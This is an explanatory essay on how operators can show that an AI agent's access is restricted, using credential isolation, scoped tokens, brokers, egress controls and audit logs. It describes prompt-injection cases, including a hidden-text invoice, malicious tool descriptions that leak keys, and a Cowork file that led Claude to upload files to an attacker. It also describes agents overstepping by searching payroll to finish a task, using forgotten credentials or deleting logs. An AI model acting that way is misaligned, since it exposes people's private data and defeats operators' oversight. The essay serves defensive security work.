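# Credential isolation and audit logs as evidence that an automated system's access is restricted

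## What an operator has to show, and to whom

An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Organizations use agents to process invoices, answer customers, write code and search internal documents. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 67% of organizations used agents to automate tasks and 52% used them to retrieve data. This work often gives agents access to systems that also hold data they have no legitimate reason to read, and customers, auditors and regulators want to know what prevents the agents from reading it.

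Two techniques can support the organization's answer. Credential isolation gives an agent its own credentials (the secrets or signed tokens that a system accepts as proof of who is calling) and keeps the secret where the agent cannot read it. A tamper-evident audit log records actions and access decisions in time order and is built so that others can detect later changes to its entries.

An operator might be a company whose accounts department uses an agent to process invoices. The agent reads each invoice that suppliers email, looks up the matching purchase order and enters a payment for a clerk to release. The company's finance system also holds payroll records, with every employee's salary and bank details. In April an employee complains to the data-protection regulator, which asks the company what the agent had access to. The company replies that in March the agent could not read payroll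 records and did not read them.

### Two claims in one sentence

"Could not" is a claim about permissions. It is true only if no credential within the agent's reach would have opened the payroll records at any moment in the month. A screenshot of the settings on 31 March covers only one moment. If an administrator investigating a bug added the agent to a group with payroll access on the 12th and removed it on the 13th, the claim would be false, but the screenshot would not show it. The company therefore needs the history of the settings over the whole month, or a known starting state plus every change since.

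The operator also needs to consider other routes to restricted data. The payroll database may reject the agent while a nightly backup of the same data sits in a shared folder where the agent looks for purchase orders. The agent may also find somebody else's key. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that organizations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

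Instructing an agent to stay out of payroll does not show that it could not access payroll. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used open-source agents and pointed out that only the language model applies such security guidance, so text it reads later can override the guidance. A permission check in the database works the same way whatever the model has read.

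The claim that an agent did not read any payroll records in March is about events, so it can be true whatever the agent's permissions were. The evidence for it is a record of every access to payroll that month, detailed enough to show who made each one. Settings cannot provide this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose agent sends email. The list of the agent's tools put no limit on recipients, which showed that the agent could write to any address but not what it had actually sent in March. A log search that finds no payroll access is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an access may have gone unrecorded.

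The first claim, that the agent could not read payroll, implies the second, that it did not. The company still has reason to argue both, because its permission records can be incomplete, as with the forgotten backup. If the database's own log records the agent reading a salary on 20 March, both claims are false, whatever the permission settings were. The second claim can also be true when the first is false. After the slip on the 12th, the company has to withdraw the first claim, but it may still be able to show that the agent read no salaries during those hours, which is probably what matters most to the employee who complained. However, a month without a single payroll read is no evidence that anything prevented one.

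### The parties, and who might spoil the record

| Party | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses actions and requests them | The invoice agent |
| Harness | Runs the agent, passes its requests on and usually writes its log | A program on the company's server |
| Operator | Runs the agent and makes the claim about its access | The company |
| Resource owner | Decides who may use a resource, meaning a system or body of data that access rules protect | The personnel department, which is responsible for payroll |
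| Auditor | Tests the claim against records | An outside firm |
| Regulator | Receives the claim and can act on it | The data-protection authority |

According to Zhao, the trust a record deserves depends on its author and on anyone else able to edit it. The harness's log and the payroll database's log might describe the same event, but different people run them. The accounts department doesn't control the database's log, but others in the company do. If an outside payroll firm hosted the database, the company would find that log much harder to alter.

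An agent can damage the record of its actions, or leave gaps in it, without any plan to deceive. Many agents can run commands on the machine that hosts them, and if the harness keeps its log as an ordinary file there, an agent told to free up disk space might delete it. An agent can also write and run a short script that opens a database. If the harness records only tool requests, the log will include the fact that the script ran but not what it read.

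An intruder has a more obvious motive for altering the log. Someone who steals the agent's key can read payroll under the agent's name and, if they can also access the log storage, delete the entries that record it.

The operator has the most to lose from an honest answer about whether the system's access is restricted, and it typically controls the harness, the permission settings, the log storage and the keys that sign the log. One employee with the right access could delete a few lines before the log goes to the auditor. Zhao's formal model therefore treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, which may leave actions out of its records. That grouping suits a regulator, but a company's own security staff, who trust their colleagues and worry mainly about intruders, can often accept weaker evidence.

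Records also disappear through no one's fault. In the same constructed case, an hour of one server's log is lost during a storage migration, so the absence of an entry for that hour can't show whether an event occurred.

### From an invoice to a log entry

Pirch and colleagues adopt a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) The invoice agent's loop starts when an email arrives. The harness combines the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the email into one text, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for example "look up purchase order 4471". The harness parses the tool call, runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text to the model again. This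 repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit on steps.

So the model reaches the finance system only through the harness. That makes the harness the obvious place to write a log, but it also means that a fault in the harness can affect the agent's actions and the record of them at once.

The finance system answers only callers that present a valid credential. Authentication uses the credential to identify the caller, here the invoice agent. Authorization determines what that caller may do, here read purchase orders but not payroll. Some common credentials are poor at identifying callers. NIST notes that a static API key (a fixed secret string that a program sends with each request) does not prove identity, because anybody who has the string can use it. A log entry that shows the invoice agent's key therefore establishes only that somebody presented the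 key.

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures let an auditor detect changes made to a record after it was created. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. Changing one character in the March log changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second log with the same hash. If the auditor noted the hash on 1 April, the company cannot hand over an edited version in June without the auditor being able to detect the change. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a file and that anyone with the matching public key can check. When the payroll database signs its log export, the auditor can confirm that the export came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. Neither technique shows that a record is true, because a company can sign a log that was missing entries from the start and the signature will still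 be valid.

### What agents change

Operators had to account for the access of automated systems long before language models. An auditor could read the source code of an ordinary invoice program, find no query to the payroll tables, and have good evidence that the program did not read them, even before opening a log. An agent has no equivalent code, because its model picks each tool call at run time. Pirch and colleagues observe that the same written instructions can produce different calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. The auditor can still inspect the harness and the tools, but if one of those tools runs arbitrary database queries, inspection reveals little about which data the agent read, and the auditor has to rely more on permissions and records.

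An agent can exceed its intended access without an attacker being involved. NIST describes agents that "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" towards a goal, and warns that even an agent with narrow permissions may exploit a vulnerability or pick up a forgotten credential. If our invoice agent couldn't match a payment to any supplier, it might guess that the payment was an employee's expense claim and, to finish the job, search payroll for the bank account number.

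Attackers make matters worse through prompt injection, which means planting text that gets a model to follow their instructions instead of those of the people it works for. This works because the model receives instructions and data together. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. Those agents were open-ended personal assistants. A company's invoice agent may have far fewer tools, but it routinely reads documents from strangers. A fraudster could send an invoice with a line hidden in white text telling the agent to include the salary table in its reply.

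The text can come from a document or from a tool's description of itself, which the model reads to decide how to use the tool. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains identity standards, discusses these descriptions in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). The response cites demonstrations by the security firm Invariant Labs in which malicious tools caused two commercial products, Claude Desktop and Cursor, to expose login keys and configuration files.

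This sets a demanding standard for the company's first claim. The permissions have to keep the invoice agent out of payroll even when it is actively trying to get in, as it will be after a successful injection.

The last change concerns whose name appears in the log. People often give an agent their own password or open session because it is the quickest way to get it working. The OpenID Foundation calls this the most pressing threat to agent systems. Its members report private equity firms whose assistants log in to document and email systems as partners of the firm, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In every log, the agent's actions then look exactly like the person's. Suppose the invoice agent runs under the finance director's account. The director is allowed to read payroll, so the claim that the agent could not read it is false. The auditor also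 can't confirm from the log that the agent did not read it, because the database shows eleven payroll reads by the director in March and the entries don't show which of them, if any, the agent made.

Two surveys suggest this is common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations in the January survey could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, a vendor in the field, 28% said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments. Both surveys asked security staff about their own employers, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

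### NIST's open questions

The US government's standards body, NIST, treats the problem as unsolved. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds worked examples of security practice with industry, published a draft concept paper that was open for comment until 2 April. In that paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask under the heading "Auditing and non-repudiation" how to make an agent's log of its own actions and intent "tamper-proof" and open to checking by others. They also ask how to secure non-repudiation for an agent's actions, so that whoever took or approved an action cannot credibly deny it later, and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorization.

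A log cannot provide everything the first question requires. Whoever owns a disk can erase it, so the realistic aim is for others to notice the erasure. Intent is even harder to establish, because a log can store the explanation a model wrote for its action, but that explanation may not be the reason the model acted. The question's wording also implies that the agent keeps its own record, which would give an outsider little evidence when the agent's conduct is in doubt.

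A recorded click on "allow" may be weak evidence that a person considered the request. NIST warned in an August post that when agents ask for approval too often, people learn to approve by reflex, which undermines the accountability that approval was supposed to provide.

The paper's questions about authorization bear on "could not". Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege (the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task requires) for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will need to do. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources. The invoice company could soon face the second question. If its agent reads bank statements to match payments, it sees the monthly salary transfers, and the company has to decide whether those are "payroll records" before anyone can check its statement.

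NIST describes most of the difficulties as decades-old identity problems and says that existing standards already allow narrow, short-lived credentials. Operators lack an agreed way to combine the existing tools for agents and to show an outsider that they have done so. Legal duties are arriving regardless. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, although Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

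The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on NIST's next steps. A follow-up post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. In November, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments but still gave the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and listed a draft project description as future work. NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper wrote "AI". NIST plans to produce a practice guide for agents inside enterprises, and the initial project leaves out agents from untrusted outside parties.

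## Separate identities and short-lived credentials for agents

If the invoice agent logs in as the finance director, the company cannot defend either of its claims about March. If the agent has its own identity, the payroll database can deny the agent access while still admitting the director, and its log can record which of them made each request. Cloud engineers built most of this technology for ordinary programs, before AI agents existed. They use the term "workload" for a particular running process, as distinct from the code on disk.

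### From a running process to a token

An agent needs a credential to prove its identity, but it should not be issued a credential until its identity has been proved. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this the bootstrap paradox in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Placing a password in the agent's configuration at installation would avoid the problem, but it would add another long-lived secret that could be stolen. It is better for the platform to establish the agent's identity by inspecting the running process from outside.

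*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how this works in SPIRE, the reference implementation of a standard called SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). SPIRE runs a small service on every machine. When the invoice agent's process starts and requests an identity, the service looks up which operating-system user it runs as, which service account the container platform gave it, the hash of the container image it started from, and the cloud provider's data about the machine. An administrator has registered in advance the values expected for the invoice agent. SPIRE issues the identity only if they match, so another program on the same machine can't get it just by requesting it.

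The process now has an identifier, for example `spiffe://company.example/accounts/invoice-agent`. The first part identifies the trust domain (the systems that rely on one issuer), and the rest identifies the workload. The WIMSE working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is defining a more general identifier of the same kind. Because anyone can claim a name, SPIRE also issues a short-lived certificate that ties the name to a public key. The process keeps the matching private key and signs with it to prove that it is the invoice agent.

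The certificate identifies the process but doesn't grant it access. To get access, the process uses OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving a program limited rights, to present the certificate to an authorization server, which decides on access for a group of systems. The server verifies the certificate, applies the company's rules and returns an access token that lets the process read purchase orders for, say, five minutes. The process requests a new token or certificate before the old one expires, and the platform can repeat its checks each time.

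These checks cover the software around the model. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, they authenticate the container and not the content. If the company stores the agent's standing instructions in a database and reaches the model over the internet, somebody could rewrite the instructions, or the supplier could replace the model, without changing the image hash. A March log entry under the agent's name therefore doesn't establish that the agent was following the instructions the auditor reviewed. SPIRE's administrator can also register a second program under the invoice agent's identifier. That person usually works for the operator, so the auditor needs the registration history for March as well as the current list.

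How finely to divide identities is an open question. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware. If the invoice agent uses one identifier for all its runs, an auditor can easily follow it through March but may be unable to pick out the run that handled a fraudster's invoice. A new identifier for each run solves this, provided the company records which agent each run belonged to.

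### Reading one token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are lists of named fields that the authorization server signs. Suppose a clerk starts the agent's run at nine on the morning of 16 March, and the agent needs to look up purchase order 4471. Its token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Clerk 118 | The agent was using authority that came from this clerk |
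| Actor (`act.sub`) | The invoice agent's SPIFFE identifier | The agent was to present the token, not the clerk in person |
| Client (`client_id`) | "accounts-agents" | The request came through this registered application |
| Audience (`aud`) | The purchase-order service | The token was not meant for payroll |
| Scope (`scope`) | Read purchase orders | The token did not permit changes or payments |
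| Expiry (`exp`) | 09:05 on 16 March | The token was no use after this time |
| Confirmation (`cnf`) | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | A thief would have needed the private key too |

The last four conclusions hold only if the receiving system checks the fields. A payroll database that verified only the signature would accept this token, because the same server signs the tokens for both systems. An auditor can test for this by sending the database a token with the wrong audience, which it should reject.

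Specialists disagree about which field should identify the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF document, puts the agent's identity in the client field and the user's in the subject field. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) objects that the client field identifies a registration, which several agents may share. If the company registers "accounts-agents" once and runs both the invoice agent and a payroll agent through it, both have the same client field. The database log would then show legitimate payroll reads by "accounts-agents", and the company couldn't prove that the invoice agent made none of them. McGuinness proposes a separate actor field, which avoids this problem. A company can get much the same result without that field by registering each agent separately, at least while the agent calls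 the finance system directly.

A token's audience and scope need to be read together. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains that a request for several scopes at several services is a request for every scope at every service. If an agent needs to read orders and write payments, and requests "read" and "write" at both the purchase-order service and the payment service, it is also requesting permission to write orders and read payments. A token with one audience and one scope is much easier to interpret.

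A token's expiry time helps an auditor work out when mistaken access ended. If the administrator who gave the agent payroll access on 12 March withdrew it at 10:00 on the 13th, the authorization server would issue no more payroll tokens. But a token issued at 09:59 would keep working until it expired, unless the database checked each token with the server. With five-minute tokens, the agent could have read payroll until 10:04. With thirty-day tokens, it could have done so until 12 April. Exchanging one token for another can extend this period, because Jones and colleagues do not require that cancelling the first token cancels the second. They also allow the server to issue a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens after the original credential has expired. The auditor has to ask about both before deciding when the access ended.

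The key matters because an ordinary access token is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. With a key-bound token, the caller must also prove it holds the private key. NIST recommends one such method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), against token theft. In a similar method from the WIMSE group, the agent's process signs details of each request, such as its address and time, so a token copied from a log file is useless by itself. An intruder who controls the agent's machine may still be able to use the key to sign new requests. Surapani and colleagues also note that a valid signature doesn't mean the request served the clerk's purpose. An agent following instructions hidden in an invoice still signs its requests correctly.

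### Acting for a person without becoming that person

The token in the example identifies both the clerk and the agent. An authorization server can issue such a token through token exchange, which the IETF standardized as RFC 8693. The agent's process sends the server a token that represents the clerk (the subject token) and one that represents itself (the actor token), along with the audience and scope it is requesting. The server validates both tokens, checks whether this agent may act for this clerk and, if so, returns a new token. Jones and colleagues call this delegation.

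Under the same standard, the server can instead issue a token that names only the clerk. The standard calls this impersonation, and the agent is then "indistinguishable from" the clerk to any system that receives the token. The actor token is optional, and the authorization server decides whether to name both parties. A company's use of token exchange therefore doesn't show that its logs distinguish agents from people, and the auditor has to decode some actual tokens to check whether they name both.

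An impersonation token is still less dangerous than a borrowed password because the server can restrict it to purchase orders and make it expire within minutes. Those limits may support the claim that the agent could not read payroll, even though the finance system's log names the clerk instead of the agent. If the authorization server logs every exchange and the finance system logs an identifier for each token it accepts, an auditor can match the two records to find which agent acted under the clerk's name.

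With a borrowed login, there is no exchange to look up. The agent has all the director's rights for as long as the password works, and the company can't cut it off without locking the director out too. NIST describes a common version of this, in which an employee runs an agent on their own computer under their local account, so its commands carry the employee's name and permissions. An agent may also pick up a login partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent ask its user for more information, and NIST warns that the agent could ask for a password. The protocol's specification warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

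Kasselman and colleagues recommend a standard flow in which the agent never sees the clerk's password. The clerk logs in to the authorization server in a browser and approves the access the agent has asked for. The server then sends the agent a one-time code, and the agent authenticates with its own credential to exchange the code for a token. For a run that no clerk starts, such as one at three in the morning, the agent can obtain a token on its own behalf, with no human as the subject. The auditor then knows that the agent acted under its own permissions, but not who, if anyone, asked for the run.

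The exchange itself needs protection. Jones and colleagues let each deployment decide whether the server must authenticate the caller. They warn that without this check, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. A thief could then exchange a stolen purchase-order token for a payroll token if the clerk's rights allowed it.

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the invoice agent asks a matching agent to find the payment for order 4471, and the matching agent asks a bank agent to search the statements. In the format McGuinness proposes, the clerk remains the subject throughout and the agents are nested actors. The bank agent, which presents the token, is outermost, followed by the matching agent and then the invoice agent. The bank system decides on access mainly from the clerk and the outermost actor, while an auditor can use the whole list to trace the request back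 to the clerk.

The nested list is only as reliable as the servers that copied it. When a request crosses into another company's systems, that company's authorization server issues a new token under its own signature. The last system in the chain can verify who issued this token, but it relies on that issuer's record of the earlier steps. If the issuer left out the matching agent, the signature would still be valid. Names are also hard to compare across companies, because each company assigns its own. McGuinness requires systems to treat two identifiers as different parties, however similar they look, unless a configured rule connects them. An auditor comparing the two companies' logs needs the same rules.

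Many systems don't preserve the chain. Surapani and colleagues give an example similar to the invoice company's. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service's log would correctly name the finance agent, but it wouldn't show that the user had authorized only reading or that the request came from a stranger's email.

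Each handover should leave the next agent with no more permission than the one before. A server can't easily check this when the systems describe permissions differently. For example, "view ledger" in one company may or may not be narrower than "read payments" in another. Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no production-ready standard lets every system along such a chain trace the authorization back to a person. In September, Surapani and colleagues still rated OAuth's support for several handovers as partial. They discuss alternatives such as macaroons, which are tokens that an agent can restrict further before passing them on, for example to one recipient or one use. Agent-specific versions also carry evidence of how each token derives from the one before, but Surapani and colleagues call these early proposals that depend on tool providers adopting them.

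### What the IETF draft assembles

Kasselman and colleagues, of Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, combine existing standards into what they call an Agent Identity Management System, without defining a new protocol. Every agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier, and a credential that ties the identifier to a key and expires at a stated time. The platform issues and renews these credentials automatically, and OAuth handles permissions. The language model must not have access to any credential. Operators can meet this rule by using a broker, a separate component that holds credentials for the agent.

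The draft covers two authentication methods, which leave different evidence of who made a request. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. This works well unless a gateway or load balancer sits between the agent and the database, because the agent's connection then ends at that intermediary and the database can identify only the intermediary. If the agent signs each request instead, the intermediary can forward the signature and the database can still verify who made the request.

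The draft also addresses users who click "allow" by reflex. The authorization server has to issue a grant, for instance after the user approves a notification on their phone, and a confirmation in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. An auditor then has a record from the authorization server as well as one from the harness, although neither record shows that the user read the request.

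Kasselman and colleagues don't cover how to turn an instruction such as "process this month's invoices" into a list of permissions, which is the step that matters most for payroll. They expect a planning step to do this before the agent requests access. An operator could therefore follow the draft exactly, decide that the task requires payroll access, and end up with an agent that is properly identified but has far too many permissions. The operator needs a separate analysis to determine whether the permissions are narrow enough.

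In September 2026 the WIMSE working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, which was replaced by a successor named draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group has taken on the work, but the IETF has not approved it as a standard. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the first version of the original draft, its security section still read "TODO Security". The July revision has text there, but it mostly refers readers to the security sections of the standards the draft combines, which don't cover problems that arise from combining them. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

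*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts the framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the platform can never reassign, so an identifier in a March log can't belong to a different agent by June. The authorization server is set up once to trust the platform's issuer and needs no separate step for each new agent, so an auditor who wants a full list of agents probably has to get it from the platform.

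### Why static keys are poor evidence

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern for agent identity". They object that a key doesn't identify whoever presents it, usually lasts a long time and is hard to replace. A key also has none of the fields in the token above, so an auditor has no audience, scope or expiry to check. NIST adds that API keys give broad access without limits on what the agent may do. Some services issue keys with restricted permissions, which helps support the claim that the agent could not read payroll but doesn't show who used the key.

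The problem gets worse as a key ages. If the company created a key two years ago, a copy that a contractor pasted into a configuration file back then would still have worked in March. To rule out misuse, the auditor would have to account for every copy made in those two years. If the agent used a token that expired after five minutes, the auditor would only have to account for copies made in those five minutes. Older systems may accept only a key or password, so Kasselman and colleagues let the agent exchange its main credential for a secondary one that the old system accepts.

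### How common shared and static credentials are

The available figures suggest that most organizations are far from this design, though the evidence is thin. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having independent identities and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys. They take both figures from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by the API-management vendor Gravitee, and give no sample size or method. They describe the organizations outside the 21.9% as using either shared keys or inherited human credentials. That would put about a third of organizations in the last group, but only if both percentages come from one question with mutually exclusive answers. The figures are consistent with the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that most organizations couldn't clearly tell agents from people.

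A figure about published code is even more poorly sourced. *IETF AIMS*, an IAMDevBox blog post, reports that among more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers (the programs that offer tools to agents), 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. The post attributes this to "an analysis" without naming it, so readers can't tell from the post how the researchers chose the servers or classified their credentials. Even a sound count of published code would give an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a server that thousands of companies use.

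In the largest sample, Entro Security, another vendor, analyzed 27 million non-human identities in company systems and found 144 for every human one, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Non-human identities include most ordinary service accounts and automated scripts, so the ratio is weak evidence about agents in particular. It does suggest how many credentials an auditor may have to sort through to find the ones an agent could use.

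## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A token that expires after five minutes can still be misused, because a program can act within that time. If the invoice agent can read its own token, a prompt injection can get the agent to send it to a stranger. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that secrets also spread without an attacker, since once a key enters a model's context, the system may copy it into conversation histories, logs, stored memories and generated code. An operator can avoid both problems by moving the credential into a broker, so that the agent never holds it. Few operators seem to have done so. The trade publication VentureBeat wrote in May 2026 that agents in most production deployments held their own tokens.

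### One request through a broker

Suppose the invoice agent needs to look up purchase order 4471. The agent runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own files and processes, and the broker runs outside it.

1. The agent's code writes a request to the finance system and puts a placeholder, such as the text "finance-key", where the credential belongs. In some designs it sends a session token instead, which identifies this run to the broker and is no use anywhere else.
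2. The request leaves the sandbox and arrives at the broker, which works out which agent sent it.
3. The broker compares the request with its rules. This agent may call the purchase-order address, so the request passes. A request to the payroll address would stop here.
4. The broker fetches the real credential, which may be an old static key or a short-lived token, and substitutes it for the placeholder.
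5. The broker forwards the request and returns the finance system's answer to the agent.
6. The broker records the agent, the time, the destination, its decision and the result, but not the credential.

A gateway should approve a call before replacing its placeholders with real credentials. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization gateway designed to work in this order, so a rejected request never contains the secret.

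*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which a small broker runs beside each agent and holds its credentials. An earlier audit of the agents had found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user of the machine could read, and in the agents' working folders. An intruder who takes over an agent can still send requests through the broker but can't steal the credentials it holds.

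The broker keeps its log outside the sandbox, so an auditor can compare it with the harness's log. Some brokers act only if a log entry exists.

### Anthropic's move to a vault

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rebuilt its hosted agent service along these lines and described the change in April 2026. In the first version, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, one container held the harness, the session record, the credentials and the environment where Claude ran code it had written. A prompt injection therefore only had to get Claude to read its own environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts, to expose the credentials. An attacker with those credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them.

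Anthropic chose not to rely on the obvious fix of giving the tokens narrower permissions, because narrow scoping "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and such assumptions keep proving wrong with newer models. The invoice company might consider a token harmless if it can only read purchase orders, without noticing that orders to a recruitment agency have salary figures attached.

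That argument applies to brokers too. An agent that never sees the token can still read those attachments through the broker. Keeping the token out of the sandbox stops anyone from copying it and using it elsewhere, but the operator still needs narrow permissions to limit what the agent can do through the broker.

Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens out of the sandbox's reach in two ways. The first applies to code repositories. While setting up the sandbox, the platform uses the repository's token to copy the repository, then configures the copy so that the agent can fetch changes from the original and send changes back without handling the token. An auditor should still search the copy's settings for a token, because git lets people store one in a repository's address, where any code running in the folder can read it.

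For other tools, Anthropic keeps the credentials in a vault behind a proxy. The agent calls the tool through the proxy, which receives a token tied to the session. The proxy then fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service. Neither the agent nor the harness receives the credential, so a fault in the harness can't leak it.

Command-line tools usually expect a key in an environment variable. In June 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* extended the vault to them with placeholders. The sandbox holds only the placeholder, and the platform attaches the real key at the network boundary. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the product documentation, explains the settings that determine how much protection this gives:

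- The operator can list the hosts that may receive the key, or choose "unrestricted".
- The operator can limit substitution to request headers, where most services expect a key. If the operator leaves this setting out, the platform also substitutes the key in the body of a request, which the agent often assembles from text it is working on. An agent under an attacker's influence could then create a page on an approved service with the placeholder as its text, and read the page back with the real key in it.
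- Substitution works only on the way out. If a tool uses the key to obtain a session token, that new token arrives in the sandbox unredacted.

Some tools, including many for Amazon's cloud, use their key to compute a signature instead of sending it. These tools fail if the sandbox holds only a placeholder key, which may tempt a developer to put the real key there. An auditor reviewing access from months earlier also needs to know how the company retires its credentials. Archiving a credential in Anthropic's vault destroys the secret but keeps the record, while deleting it removes both.

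### Docker's placeholders

Docker sells sandboxes that run coding agents on a developer's own computer. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, and the broker runs outside it, on the host computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the agent sees only a stand-in value such as "proxy-managed", while the real key normally stays in the operating system's password store. Docker's *Architecture* follows one request step by step and shows that the broker checks the destination before it looks up the key.

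The service provider runs the broker for Anthropic's vault. In Docker's local version, one developer may control the agent, the broker and the rules, so it gives an outsider weaker evidence that the agent's access is restricted. Docker lets an organization's administrators set the rules centrally, and an auditor should ask whether they have.

Docker's documentation also lists ways a real secret can still enter the sandbox:

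- A setting called OAuth passthrough sends the real token from a login into the sandbox.
- A service may repeat the secret in its response, for example in an error message that quotes the request. For one class of secrets, Docker searches responses for the value and its common encodings and masks them. The filter misses a secret that the service splits across separate fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which travel over a long-lived two-way connection.
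- Somebody may set a key by hand inside the sandbox.
- The project folder may contain one. Docker has a mode that protects a code repository from changes, but Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the agent can still read every file in it. That includes the `.env` files where developers keep passwords and which they deliberately leave out of version control.

A company that uses Docker's sandboxes has to show an auditor how it configured them and what was in the folders it shared with them. The auditor can't infer from the use of sandboxes alone that an agent had no access to secrets.

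### Closing the other routes out

A broker is good evidence of restricted access only if all the agent's outbound traffic has to pass through it. For example, if a finance system accepts only a credential that the broker holds, a direct request from the agent fails. But a forgotten key or an open shared folder would still let the agent bypass the broker, which would have no record of the connection.

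The operator has to close these routes at the network level, because configuring the agent's programs to use the broker doesn't guarantee that they will. Developers normally configure them with an environment variable, and Anthropic warns in its deployment guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, that some programs ignore the variable. An agent can also write such a program itself. On a single machine, the operator can give the agent's container no network connection, only a local channel to the broker. In a cloud, the operator can put the agent on a private network without a route to the internet and set the firewall to block all outbound traffic except to the broker.

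The rules need to cover more than web traffic. Docker sends all outbound TCP connections, which carry web and most database traffic, through the host. It blocks ICMP, a protocol for network diagnostics, and leaves UDP, a general-purpose protocol like TCP, off by default. It also applies its rules to DNS lookups, which translate names into addresses. An agent could otherwise leak data by encoding it in the names it looks up.

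When the agent opens an HTTPS connection through an ordinary proxy, encryption also hides almost everything except the destination's name, so the proxy can't insert a credential or tell a purchase-order request from a payroll request on the same server. Anthropic adds that code in the sandbox may be able to declare an allowed name and reach a different host. The broker can solve both problems by decrypting the traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again, provided the sandbox trusts the broker's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can call a custom tool, and a service outside the sandbox makes the encrypted request.

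An agent can leak data even through an approved destination. *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a case in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, that Anthropic learned of from an outside report. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork can't work without access to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic now treats each approved domain as a "capability grant" that opens every function the domain offers, and its new proxy passes requests to those servers only if they carry the sandbox's own session token. The invoice company's broker needs a similar rule, because a fraudster could print a key to their own account on an invoice. Operators can't assume that a broker has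 such a rule. Docker's, for example, doesn't strip credentials that the agent supplies in unencrypted requests.

### What an auditor can inspect and test

An auditor can start with the firewall rules, the network routes and the broker's list of destinations. They should ask for the rules in force, which may differ from the ones the operator wrote. Docker has a command that prints all active rules. Docker's default rules include wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides the AI ones. The firm Pluto Security tested Anthropic's hosted agents and found that they had full internet access unless the customer changed a setting. It also found that the sandbox could reach some Anthropic systems that weren't on the customer's list. As with permission settings, the auditor needs the history of these rules for all of March.

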